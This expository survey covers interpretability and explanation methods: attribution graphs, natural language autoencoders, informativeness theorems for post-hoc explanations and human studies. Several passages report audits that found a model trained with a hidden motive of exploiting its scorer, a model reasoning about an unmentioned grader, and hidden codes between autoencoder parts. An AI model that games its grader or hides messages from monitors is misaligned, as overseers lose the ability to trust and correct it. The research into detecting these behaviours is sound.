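Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explained individual outputs of dense models, including Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first trained a replacement for part of each model, built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a smaller, 18-layer model, they tested the largest replacement on prompts where the original model predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top choice matched the original's on half of these prompts.

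To explain a particular output, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement model match the original exactly on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph showing how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to the answer.

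The graph also includes the corrections, but nobody has explained them. The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moves from one word to another but not why the model moves it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers typically remove nine-tenths of the nodes, and the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. At one second per connection, a graph with 30,000 connections would take more than eight hours to read, and it explains one token on one prompt. The diagrams in the paper group similar features into a few boxes, and the 20% figure doesn't include whatever this grouping loses.

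Researchers can test a graph by changing a feature and observing how the original model responds. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a case in which a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature on the way to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of test the best available, because the model's answer could have refuted the explanation, but each graph takes a lot of human work. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

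### Squeezing a model's state into words

Other methods compress a model's internal state into a description short enough to read. A second model then tries to recover that state, or predict the first model's behaviour, from the description alone.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an encoder takes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, and picks 16 concepts per token from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, also a language model, uses only this list to answer questions about the original model. The encoder is not given the questions, so its list has to be useful for many of them. By Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, with 7 bits for each concept's strength, the list takes 352 bits per token, compared with 65,536 bits for the 4,096 activations behind it at 16 bits each.

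This compression reduces the decoder's performance more on some questions than on others. On questions about what the model had assumed about a user's age or gender, the decoder did about as well as one that saw all the activations. It did much worse on one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the 16-concept limit, the decoder recognised the harmful request more than three times as often. Training on more text helped the decoder, but the concepts' interpretability scores began to level off at around 100 million tokens.

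The lists may also be easier for the decoder to use than for a person. In one example, the model had information suggesting that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person might guess from these names that the user was a man, or that the conversation was about someone called Jeff.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use ordinary English. Their method has two parts, both of them language models. The verbaliser turns the activations at one token into a text of under 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns this text back into activations. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

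FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the list of activations, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average over many texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. For three Claude models, the method scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not depend on whether the text is readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score rose. The researchers now first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

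### What a good recovery score proves

A high score shows that the text contains information the reconstructor can use, but a person may not be able to use it. The two parts could have developed a private code, for example one that used the order of the paragraphs to carry a message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in each text, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. The scores fell only slightly, so there was little sign of a code.

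False statements can also carry information. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes an autoencoder that began its training on deliberately false statements about each text. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that began normally, although another language model judged 99.3% of its statements implausible. Even in the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% as the score improved.

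One reason may be that the texts nearly always quote the last token correctly. An autoencoder that learned to write only the paragraph about that token scored 0.67. The false statements may also follow a pattern. If an autoencoder always described contracts as recipes and recipes as sonnets, the reconstructor would learn the pattern and could recover the activations perfectly, while a human reader would be wrong every time.

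Šekrst and Geld argue that the recovery score tests whether a text identifies a state, not whether it describes the state accurately. A serial number, similarly, identifies a model without describing it. Suzuki and Wang had to exclude serial numbers from their definition of a faithful explanation, but the recovery score has no rule excluding such identifiers.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave the texts to a language model that had played no part in the training. The model used them to answer questions about the original passage and to pick its true continuation from ten options. The researchers also checked how many claims in each text were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. The table gives their results for four autoencoders released by Anthropic.

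| Model explained | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Despite these errors, the texts are useful because they often get the theme right even when the details are wrong. One passage gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained three different names, all wrong, but a reader could still tell from it that the passage was about someone's real name.

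When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and poor writing increased along with the recovery score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, so the increase may not be inevitable. They also found that deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

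Newer training methods reduce the problem. Lek and colleagues rewarded the verbaliser for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations, not just their average. This kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones during the last 50 rounds of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout a long training run, the texts became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

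Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make the texts less useful. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the texts became worse at revealing unspoken steps in a calculation and when a book was written, even as the recovery score kept rising. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that recovering activations more accurately doesn't necessarily mean recovering the model's behaviour more accurately.

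In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help predict behaviour. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a change like this would alter the behaviour.

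Its predictions didn't improve with access to a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. The natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the real effects. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even a perfect description of the activations wouldn't help much with this kind of question.

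The readers in these experiments were nearly all language models, which may notice different things from a person.

### Frontier-sized models

Anthropic has applied attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders to models near the frontier, and it uses the autoencoders to audit its models before release. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculation tool's wrong answer, both methods indicated that it had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand. An early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the autoencoder's texts showed that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Bazzani and Mossing report that an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 found cases in which the model seemed to reason about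 a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

People can learn true and useful things from these texts, but they have to check what they learn by other means. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the texts for themes and trusting a specific claim more when it appears at several tokens.

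They also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden motive of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data, while a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. But the natural language autoencoder didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

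Full coverage would take far too long to read. A 500-token text is about 375 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read, and it describes one layer at one token. Reading one text for every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take about 260 hours. Generating the texts also becomes impractical for conversations longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

None of these studies measures how much of a frontier model's overall behaviour an explanation of a given length can cover. A score of 0.6 means the texts recover 60% of the variation in one layer's activations, averaged over many passages. A rare trick like the 4417 rule would hardly affect that average.

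Sparse networks could in principle allow a more complete explanation, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. They also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, or training a sparse copy of a large model that covers only one important area, such as deception. They have tried the copying on small, four-layer models. In one experiment, the sparse copy kept a record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text. When they altered that record and translated the change back into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

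## What an explanation of one decision rules out

An explanation can be short and accurate but give its reader no new information, for example if it only repeats the decision. A measure of what an explanation adds has to subtract what the reader already knew.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the models that a reader considers possible before and after an explanation. Its theorems cover post-hoc explanations of single predictions, for models whose inputs are rows of a table, such as an applicant's income and debts.

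### Non-trivial and informative explanations

The reader's background knowledge is a class F of functions, one of which is the model f. F might contain every differentiable function, or only decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row. The reader first learns the model's output for an input x₀ and then receives an explanation, e(f, x₀). This leaves two smaller sets:

P = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

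Q = {g in P : e(g, x₀) = e(f, x₀)}

P contains the functions that fit the prediction, and Q contains the functions in P that also fit the explanation. If a prediction can have several valid explanations, as with counterfactuals, Q contains every function in P for which the given explanation is valid.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, which makes Q smaller than P. This is a weak requirement. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero at almost every input. A reader told that the slope is zero at an income of $40,000 can rule out trees that split applicants at exactly $40,000. But a tree that splits them a hundredth of a cent lower is still possible, and it almost certainly makes the same decisions about everyone else as a tree that was ruled out.

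An informative explanation has to rule out some behaviour on other inputs. An explanation is informative for n if, when n more inputs are drawn at random, there is a probability above zero that some function in P gives a combination of outputs on those inputs that no function in Q gives. A method is informative for the class F if, for every model in F and almost every x₀, its explanations are informative for all large enough n. It is fully uninformative if its explanations are not informative for any n. The zero slope of a tree is therefore non-trivial but uninformative.

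### What a slope tells the reader

A gradient explanation gives the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. Take a model with one input, and suppose the reader knows that f(0) = 1 and that the slope there is 2. If the model were a straight line, f(0.5) would be 2. But the function

1 + 2x + 4(v − 2)x²

also equals 1 at zero and has a slope of 2 there, and at 0.5 it equals v, which can be any number. With v = 10, for example, it is 1 + 2x + 32x². The slope therefore fixes nothing at 0.5 for a reader who thinks that any differentiable function is possible.

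Günther and colleagues prove that the same is true of any finite set of test inputs:

1. Take any function g that fits the prediction, and draw n test inputs at random from a continuous distribution.
2. With probability 1, none of them is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them.
3. Build a new function that equals the real model f in the inner half of the ball and g everywhere outside the ball, with a smooth join in between.
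4. The new function has the right output and the right slope at x₀, so it belongs to Q. It also gives the same outputs as g on every test input.

Learning the slope does not rule out any combination of outputs that was possible before. Similar constructions work for polynomials of any degree, and for smooth functions whose slope never exceeds a known limit. They even work if the reader knows the model stays within a small distance ε of some straight line, because a wiggle too small to matter elsewhere can give the function almost any slope at one point.

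The result changes if the reader also knows that the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is always between −1 and 1. At a distance t from zero, the slope must then lie between 2 − t and 2 + t. Integrating these bounds from 0 to 0.5 shows that f(0.5) is within 0.5²/2 = 0.125 of the straight line's value.

| What the reader knows, besides f(0) = 1 | Possible values of f(0.5) |
| --- | --- |
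| Nothing | Any number |
| The slope at 0 is 2 | Any number |
| The second derivative is at most 1 in size | Any number |
| Both | 1.875 to 2.125 |

The guarantee about the model made the explanation informative, but it would have been useless on its own because a straight line of any slope satisfies it. It also limits the output much less as distance increases, and at x = 3 the output could be anything from 2.5 to 11.5.

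A developer can restrict the guarantee to the area around x₀ by supplying a radius and a limit on how fast the slope changes within it. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation locally stable and prove that it is informative even for smooth functions whose slope could change arbitrarily fast elsewhere. In the example, a radius of 0.6 and a limit of 1 would give the same range for f(0.5).

### Counterfactuals, SHAP scores and anchors

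The other common methods follow the same pattern. In this table, "deep trees" are decision trees with no limit on the number of questions, and "shallow trees" are decision trees with a known limit.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, polynomials | Functions with known limits on the slope and its rate of change |
| Any counterfactual | Deep trees, differentiable functions | Shallow trees |
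| Nearest counterfactual | | Deep trees, differentiable functions |
| SHAP scores | Deep trees | Shallow trees |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | Deep trees | Shallow trees |
| Anchor, precision 100% | | Deep trees |

A counterfactual shows the decision at one other point, and a complicated enough model could reverse that decision at a point very close by. The nearest counterfactual rules out much more, because everyone closer to the applicant than that point must get the same decision as the applicant. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

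An applicant's SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that applicant and its average output. If income is the model's only input, its SHAP score equals this difference. For example, if the average credit score is 0.5 and the applicant's is 0.7, the SHAP score is +0.2, whether a higher income would raise the credit score, lower it or not change it. With several inputs, SHAP scores also depend on the model's outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the inputs vary continuously, random test applicants almost surely share none, so a deep tree can give them any credit scores and still produce the required SHAP scores.

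An anchor's precision is the share of people in its region who get the same decision as the applicant. If precision is 100%, the reader knows the decision for everyone in the region, but at 99%, any small group of test applicants could belong to the 1% who get a different decision.

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients, counterfactuals, SHAP explanations or non-overlapping anchors is still uninformative for the rich classes. The result holds even when a bank computes every explanation exactly and wants its customers to understand.

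### Information about the prediction

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, subtract the reader's background knowledge in a different way. They represent it by a summary u of the case, such as the reader's own rough prediction, and score an explanation e by

I(e; ŷ | u),

the mutual information between e and the model's prediction ŷ for a reader who already has u. The best explanation is the one with the highest score among those allowed, for example those that reveal at most two inputs.

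Suppose a credit score is 3a + 2b + c, where a, b and c are independent inputs that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The score's variance is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If an explanation may reveal only one input, a reader who knows none of them learns most from a, which reduces the variance to 5 and provides ½ log₂(14/5) = 0.74 bits of information. A loan officer who already knows a learns nothing from that explanation. The officer would learn most from b, which reduces the variance from 5 to 1 and provides ½ log₂(5/1) = 1.16 bits.

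Jung and Nardelli's measure gives every explanation a score of zero for the rejected applicant, who already has the prediction, and for the clerk, who could work it out. For a reader without the prediction, an explanation that just states it scores highest, as with the information bottleneck, unless the list of allowed explanations excludes it. Günther and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the reader the prediction first and then considering what the explanation adds about other inputs. However, Jung and Nardelli's measure shows how informative an explanation is, whereas the definition of an informative explanation determines only whether it is informative.

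### Short certificates

An applicant may care more about whether the network's decision was right than about how the network works. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) offer a few of the training examples as evidence that a decision is right. They assume that the correct answers follow some rule in a known class H, and that at most b of the training examples are wrong. The evidence, called a certificate, is a set of training examples such that every rule in H that disagrees with at most b of them gives the same answer for the new case.

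Suppose everyone agrees that the bank should reject people whose debts exceed some percentage of their income, but nobody knows the percentage. Our applicant's debts are 45% of income. If all the training examples are correct, one example of a rejection at 43% proves that rejecting our applicant was right. If one example might be wrong, two such examples are enough. An applicant at 41% may have no certificate, for instance if the nearest examples are an approval at 38% and a rejection at 43%.

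The length of a certificate depends on the class of rules. If the correct rule compares a weighted sum of d inputs with zero, d examples are enough whenever a certificate exists and no example is wrong, even if the training set has billions. But suppose exactly one of 1,000 accounts is fraudulent. Proving that it is the last one requires all 999 examples of honest accounts, because if one were left out, that account could be the fraudulent one instead. Blum and colleagues prove that a quantity called the hollow star number gives the exact worst-case length for any class. If this number is s when no example is wrong, allowing for b wrong examples raises the worst-case length from s − 1 to at least (b + 1)(s − 1).

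A certificate is evidence that a prediction is correct, but it may reveal nothing about the network that made the prediction. A network that rejected the 45% applicant because of a 4417-style trick would come with the same certificate as one that used no such trick.

In all three accounts, the same explanation can be very useful to one reader and useless to another, depending on the reader's prior knowledge, which appears as the class F, the summary u or the class H. More knowledge can make an explanation more useful, as with the limit on the second derivative, or make it redundant. For example, telling readers the slope adds nothing if they already know that the model is a straight line with a slope of 2.

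### How far the results apply to trained models

The negative theorems assume that the reader can't rule out very strange functions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to think that neural networks are rich enough for this assumption to matter. It considers a user who has only the scores from SHAP, or from the related method Integrated Gradients, and must choose between two hypotheses, such as whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Under mild conditions, no way of using the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The class of models only has to include enough functions made of straight pieces, and ReLU networks, a common type, can reproduce any such function exactly.

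The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, which training might rarely produce. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that these methods can also fail on average, both in theory for randomly chosen polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Günther and colleagues illustrate the problem with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) whose decision changes almost immediately beyond the counterfactual.

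People do draw conclusions that the theorems rule out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of clinical trials, took SHAP scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's result. In general, a score of zero doesn't show that the model's output is insensitive to that input.

The positive theorems are also weaker than they look, because they hold for any known limit on a tree's depth, however large. A tree of depth 30 can have about a billion leaves, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees uses enough test inputs to put at least one in every leaf. Similarly, if the limit on the second derivative in the slope example were 100 instead of 1, f(0.5) could be anywhere from −10.5 to 14.5. The gradient would still be informative by the definition, but of little use. Günther and colleagues leave for future work the question of how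 much information an explanation carries.

They also leave text and language models for later. The problem isn't confined to tabular data, since Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments include image classification, but extending the definition to text would take some care. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Because this number is finite, a large enough test sample could include every prompt, if each has some chance of occurring. Any non-trivial explanation would then count as informative, even if it ruled out only one strange answer to one prompt.

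### Inferences that are only probable

Arguably, an explanation can be informative without ruling anything out with certainty. If a reader expected half the people in an anchor's region to be rejected, learning that the anchor has 99% precision reduces their uncertainty about a random person there from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. Yet for deep trees, this anchor counts as uninformative under the definition.

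This is because the definition starts with the test applicants, and then someone looks for a function in Q that fits any desired set of decisions about them. For any ten people in the region, there is a tree that approves all ten and still rejects 99% of the region. But the bank trained its model before these people applied. If they are a random sample from the region, a model that rejects 99% of it has a one in 10²⁰ chance of approving all ten. The anchor therefore supports a reliable statement about frequencies, which matters to a bank or a regulator even if it guarantees nothing to any one applicant. SHAP scores also give a little of this kind of information, because together with the prediction they reveal the model's average output.

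This defence doesn't work for gradients or ordinary counterfactuals. In the proof for gradients, the ball around x₀ can be arbitrarily small, so for every function in P there is one in Q that behaves differently for only a tiny share of applicants. Readers therefore can't infer frequencies from the slope either, unless they consider some functions more likely than others. For example, if a reader is 90% sure that the model is nearly straight between 0 and 0.5, and the slope gives them no reason to doubt it, they can reasonably expect f(0.5) to be about 2.

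Most everyday learning relies on inferences that are probable rather than certain. If a model could be any differentiable function, and none were more likely than another, even a million of its outputs would not help a reader predict the next one. Probable inferences should therefore count as information, but their value depends on whether the reader's expectations are right. Günther and colleagues mention high-probability arguments as a possible extension, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. They are concerned with high-risk decisions, where people expect an explanation to be reliable.

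Someone with access to the model can often do better by testing it directly, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the question is clear. An auditor who wants to know f(0.5) can run the model on 0.5. If 1,000 randomly chosen applicants include no exception to a rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 0.3% of all applicants, though this test could still miss the 4417 trick.

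### Attaching guarantees to explanations

The title of the first version of Günther and colleagues' paper, from August 2025, said that informative explanations "only exist for simple functions". The version of 30 November 2026 is titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which fits the theorems better because they concern classes of functions rather than individual ones. The bank's original network is very simple, since it follows a one-line rule. But a customer who doesn't know this can't conclude from "You would have been approved with $2,000 less debt" that cutting debts by $3,000 would also work. The bank has to make the model simple and also disclose that it is.

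The revision also replaced the earlier definition, which required the explanation to reduce the class's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels. Every explanation that meets the old definition also meets the new one, and some meet only the new one, so the negative results are now stronger.

Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, still uses the old wording in the title of a talk she is due to give in Paris on 9 December 2026. According to the abstract published by NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, she will question the use of post-hoc explanations for complex models in a legal context and propose adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to them.

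Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) work this proposal out in detail in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 who would get a loan if her bank balance were $14,000 instead of $4,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving slightly too much won't hurt, but neither assumption follows from the counterfactual.

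An explanation card lists which changes in an applicant's circumstances could invalidate the advice she was given. To make one, the provider finds a range for each input within which the decision stays favourable, checks whether raising an input further could reverse it, and puts the results into ordinary language. In an example based on German credit data, the model is a decision tree and the applicant is advised to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, more savings are fine and housing doesn't matter, but opening a checking account would invalidate the advice, and a new job might.

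Most of the information on such a card comes from the guarantees. Once applicants know the whole range of inputs that leads to approval, the original counterfactual is just one point in that range. For the bank's own network, the most complete card would state the 40% rule, which would make the counterfactual unnecessary. Providers can read these ranges off a small decision tree, but for a large network they would have to prove a claim about every input in the range, and applicants would have to trust the proof or the bank. The card is also about four times as long as the counterfactual alone, so it takes more effort to read.

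## What people take in from an explanation

An explanation card could include every guarantee an applicant needs and still be useless to someone who can't follow it. The number of bits in an explanation is only an upper limit on how much information the reader takes in. The actual amount depends on what the reader can work out in the time available.

### Usable information

Mutual information does not measure how hard a message is to understand. Suppose the bank's head office sends a branch two copies of a paragraph about each loan decision, one in plain English and one encrypted. The bank rejects half of all applicants, so a clerk who reads the plain copy gains 1 bit of information about the decision. The encrypted copy has the same mutual information with the decision, because anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the paragraph from it, but the clerk cannot understand it.

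Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that separates the two copies. They start with a set V of prediction rules that a particular observer is able to use. Each rule p turns what the observer sees, X, into probabilities for the outcome, Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best of these rules:

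H_V(Y | X) = min E[log₂(1/p(Y | X))], over all rules p in V.

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who sees nothing. The usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

None of the clerk's rules does better than a coin toss on the encrypted copy, so that copy has about zero usable information. The plain copy has 1 bit for a careful clerk and 0.53 bits for one who misreads one paragraph in ten. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible rule, but it can be far lower when V is smaller, as in this example.

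Decrypting the message raises its usable information from zero to 1 bit. It can't raise the mutual information, because no calculation on a message can, according to a theorem called the data processing inequality. Explanations can help in the same way. Someone who has a model's file already has everything that determines its outputs, so an explanation computed from the file adds no information in Shannon's sense. It helps by putting some of the file's information into a form the reader can use.

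On average, usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring X. Real readers don't always ignore an explanation when they should. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when the observer would have predicted better without the input. Suppose a reader thinks a model is 50% likely to approve an applicant, then reads a persuasive explanation and lowers the figure to 10%. If the model approves the applicant, the measure for that case is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.3 bits.

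### What slows readers down

Two explanations of the same length can take very different amounts of effort to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured several kinds of complexity separately. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the results of 367. Most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions. Participants used a list of rules to work out which foods or medicines a computer system would recommend to an alien. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew.

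| Change to the list of rules | Extra time per question |
| --- | --- |
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately and naming them | 8 to 13 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not statistically significant) |

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues asked people to put accuracy first and speed second. Questions about what would happen if one input changed were harder. People took longer over most of them and got more of them wrong.

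People were faster when the rules spelled out a whole concept each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. The researchers had expected names to help, since they are a standard way to shorten a text. A code that saves bits can therefore slow the reader down. However, the experiment was a hard test for names, because the concepts were unfamiliar and each name appeared only twice after its definition. Names might well save time overall for someone who met the same concept hundreds of times.

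The way detail is presented also matters. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares summaries with detailed explanations shown either all at once or in stages. Readers who could open more detail when they wanted it took in significantly more than those who had a summary, and reported about the same mental effort. Readers who got all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than those with a summary. Readers' comfort with the summaries did not show that the summaries were adequate.

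### When eight numbers are too many

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw a formula with two features: $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Others saw a formula with eight features. Two more groups saw the same models' predictions without the formulas. On the ordinary apartments in the test, the two models gave the same predictions after rounding, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

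The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The rest guessed the model's prediction for each apartment before seeing it. Those with the two-feature formula came closest, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Those with the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Their explanation was perfectly faithful and fitted on a screen, but presumably few of them did the arithmetic.

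Seeing a formula also made people worse at noticing a mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two-feature formula priced it at $1.5 million because it gives full value to every bathroom. Participants who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those with a black box. The difference was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, or $37,000. In the second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations.

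The third experiment found no such difference among 1,000 people who had estimated every price themselves before hearing about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formulas had distracted people in the earlier experiments from the odd combination of rooms, and they tested this on another 800 people. The difference returned, at just over a third of a standard deviation, but it largely disappeared when a message in red pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so this message helped people more than an exact account of the whole model did.

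### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can make people more confident in their predictions of a model's answers without making those predictions much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related questions. The volunteers then predicted again, this time with GPT-4's explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

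The improvement is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The figures for people are too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract of a consistent improvement for both people and language models.

The five-point scale doesn't convert neatly into probabilities, but an example shows how overconfidence can outweigh higher accuracy. Someone who is right 61.4% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure scores 0.04 bits per question better than a coin toss, while someone who is right 63.4% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.31 bits worse.

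The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also settled the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a reader could infer from this how GPT-4 would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch. People did badly when a persuasive detail had no bearing on the new answer. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

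### How to test an explanation

Asking readers whether an explanation is good would not have revealed this problem. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that measures predictions instead. It follows four rules:

- People make predictions about cases other than the ones explained, or about altered versions of them, because many explanations give away the model's output.
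- They make the same predictions before and after seeing explanations, which shows how much they could have learned from the examples alone.
- The model is wrong in half the cases, so people can't do well by giving the correct answer instead of the model's.
- They have to answer every question, so a method can't score well by covering only a few easy cases.

Thirty-two students took 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. They predicted whether a model would call a film review positive, or whether it would place a person's income above $50,000. Before seeing any explanations, they were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes.

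Only two results showed a clear improvement. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8), and a method that shows a similar case from the training data raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points (±8.6). The effects of the other methods, including anchors, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so one "clear" result might be expected by chance. The margins of error are also wide enough that the study could have missed a useful effect.

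One failure involved the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the model's classification after several words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The anchor applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", and only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

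The students also rated the explanations on a seven-point scale. A mix of several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may therefore contain almost no information about whether an explanation improves accuracy.

These rules detect an explanation that raises ratings but not accuracy. To detect overconfidence as well, a test would have to collect probabilities and score them in bits, as in the coin-toss example. A placebo, meaning an explanation that sounds equally good but comes from another source, would also help.

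### Explanations written by language models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used such a placebo. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. One pair might be two patients who differ in age and blood pressure. A model diagnosed the first patient and explained its answer, and five other language models predicted its diagnosis of the second patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

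gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

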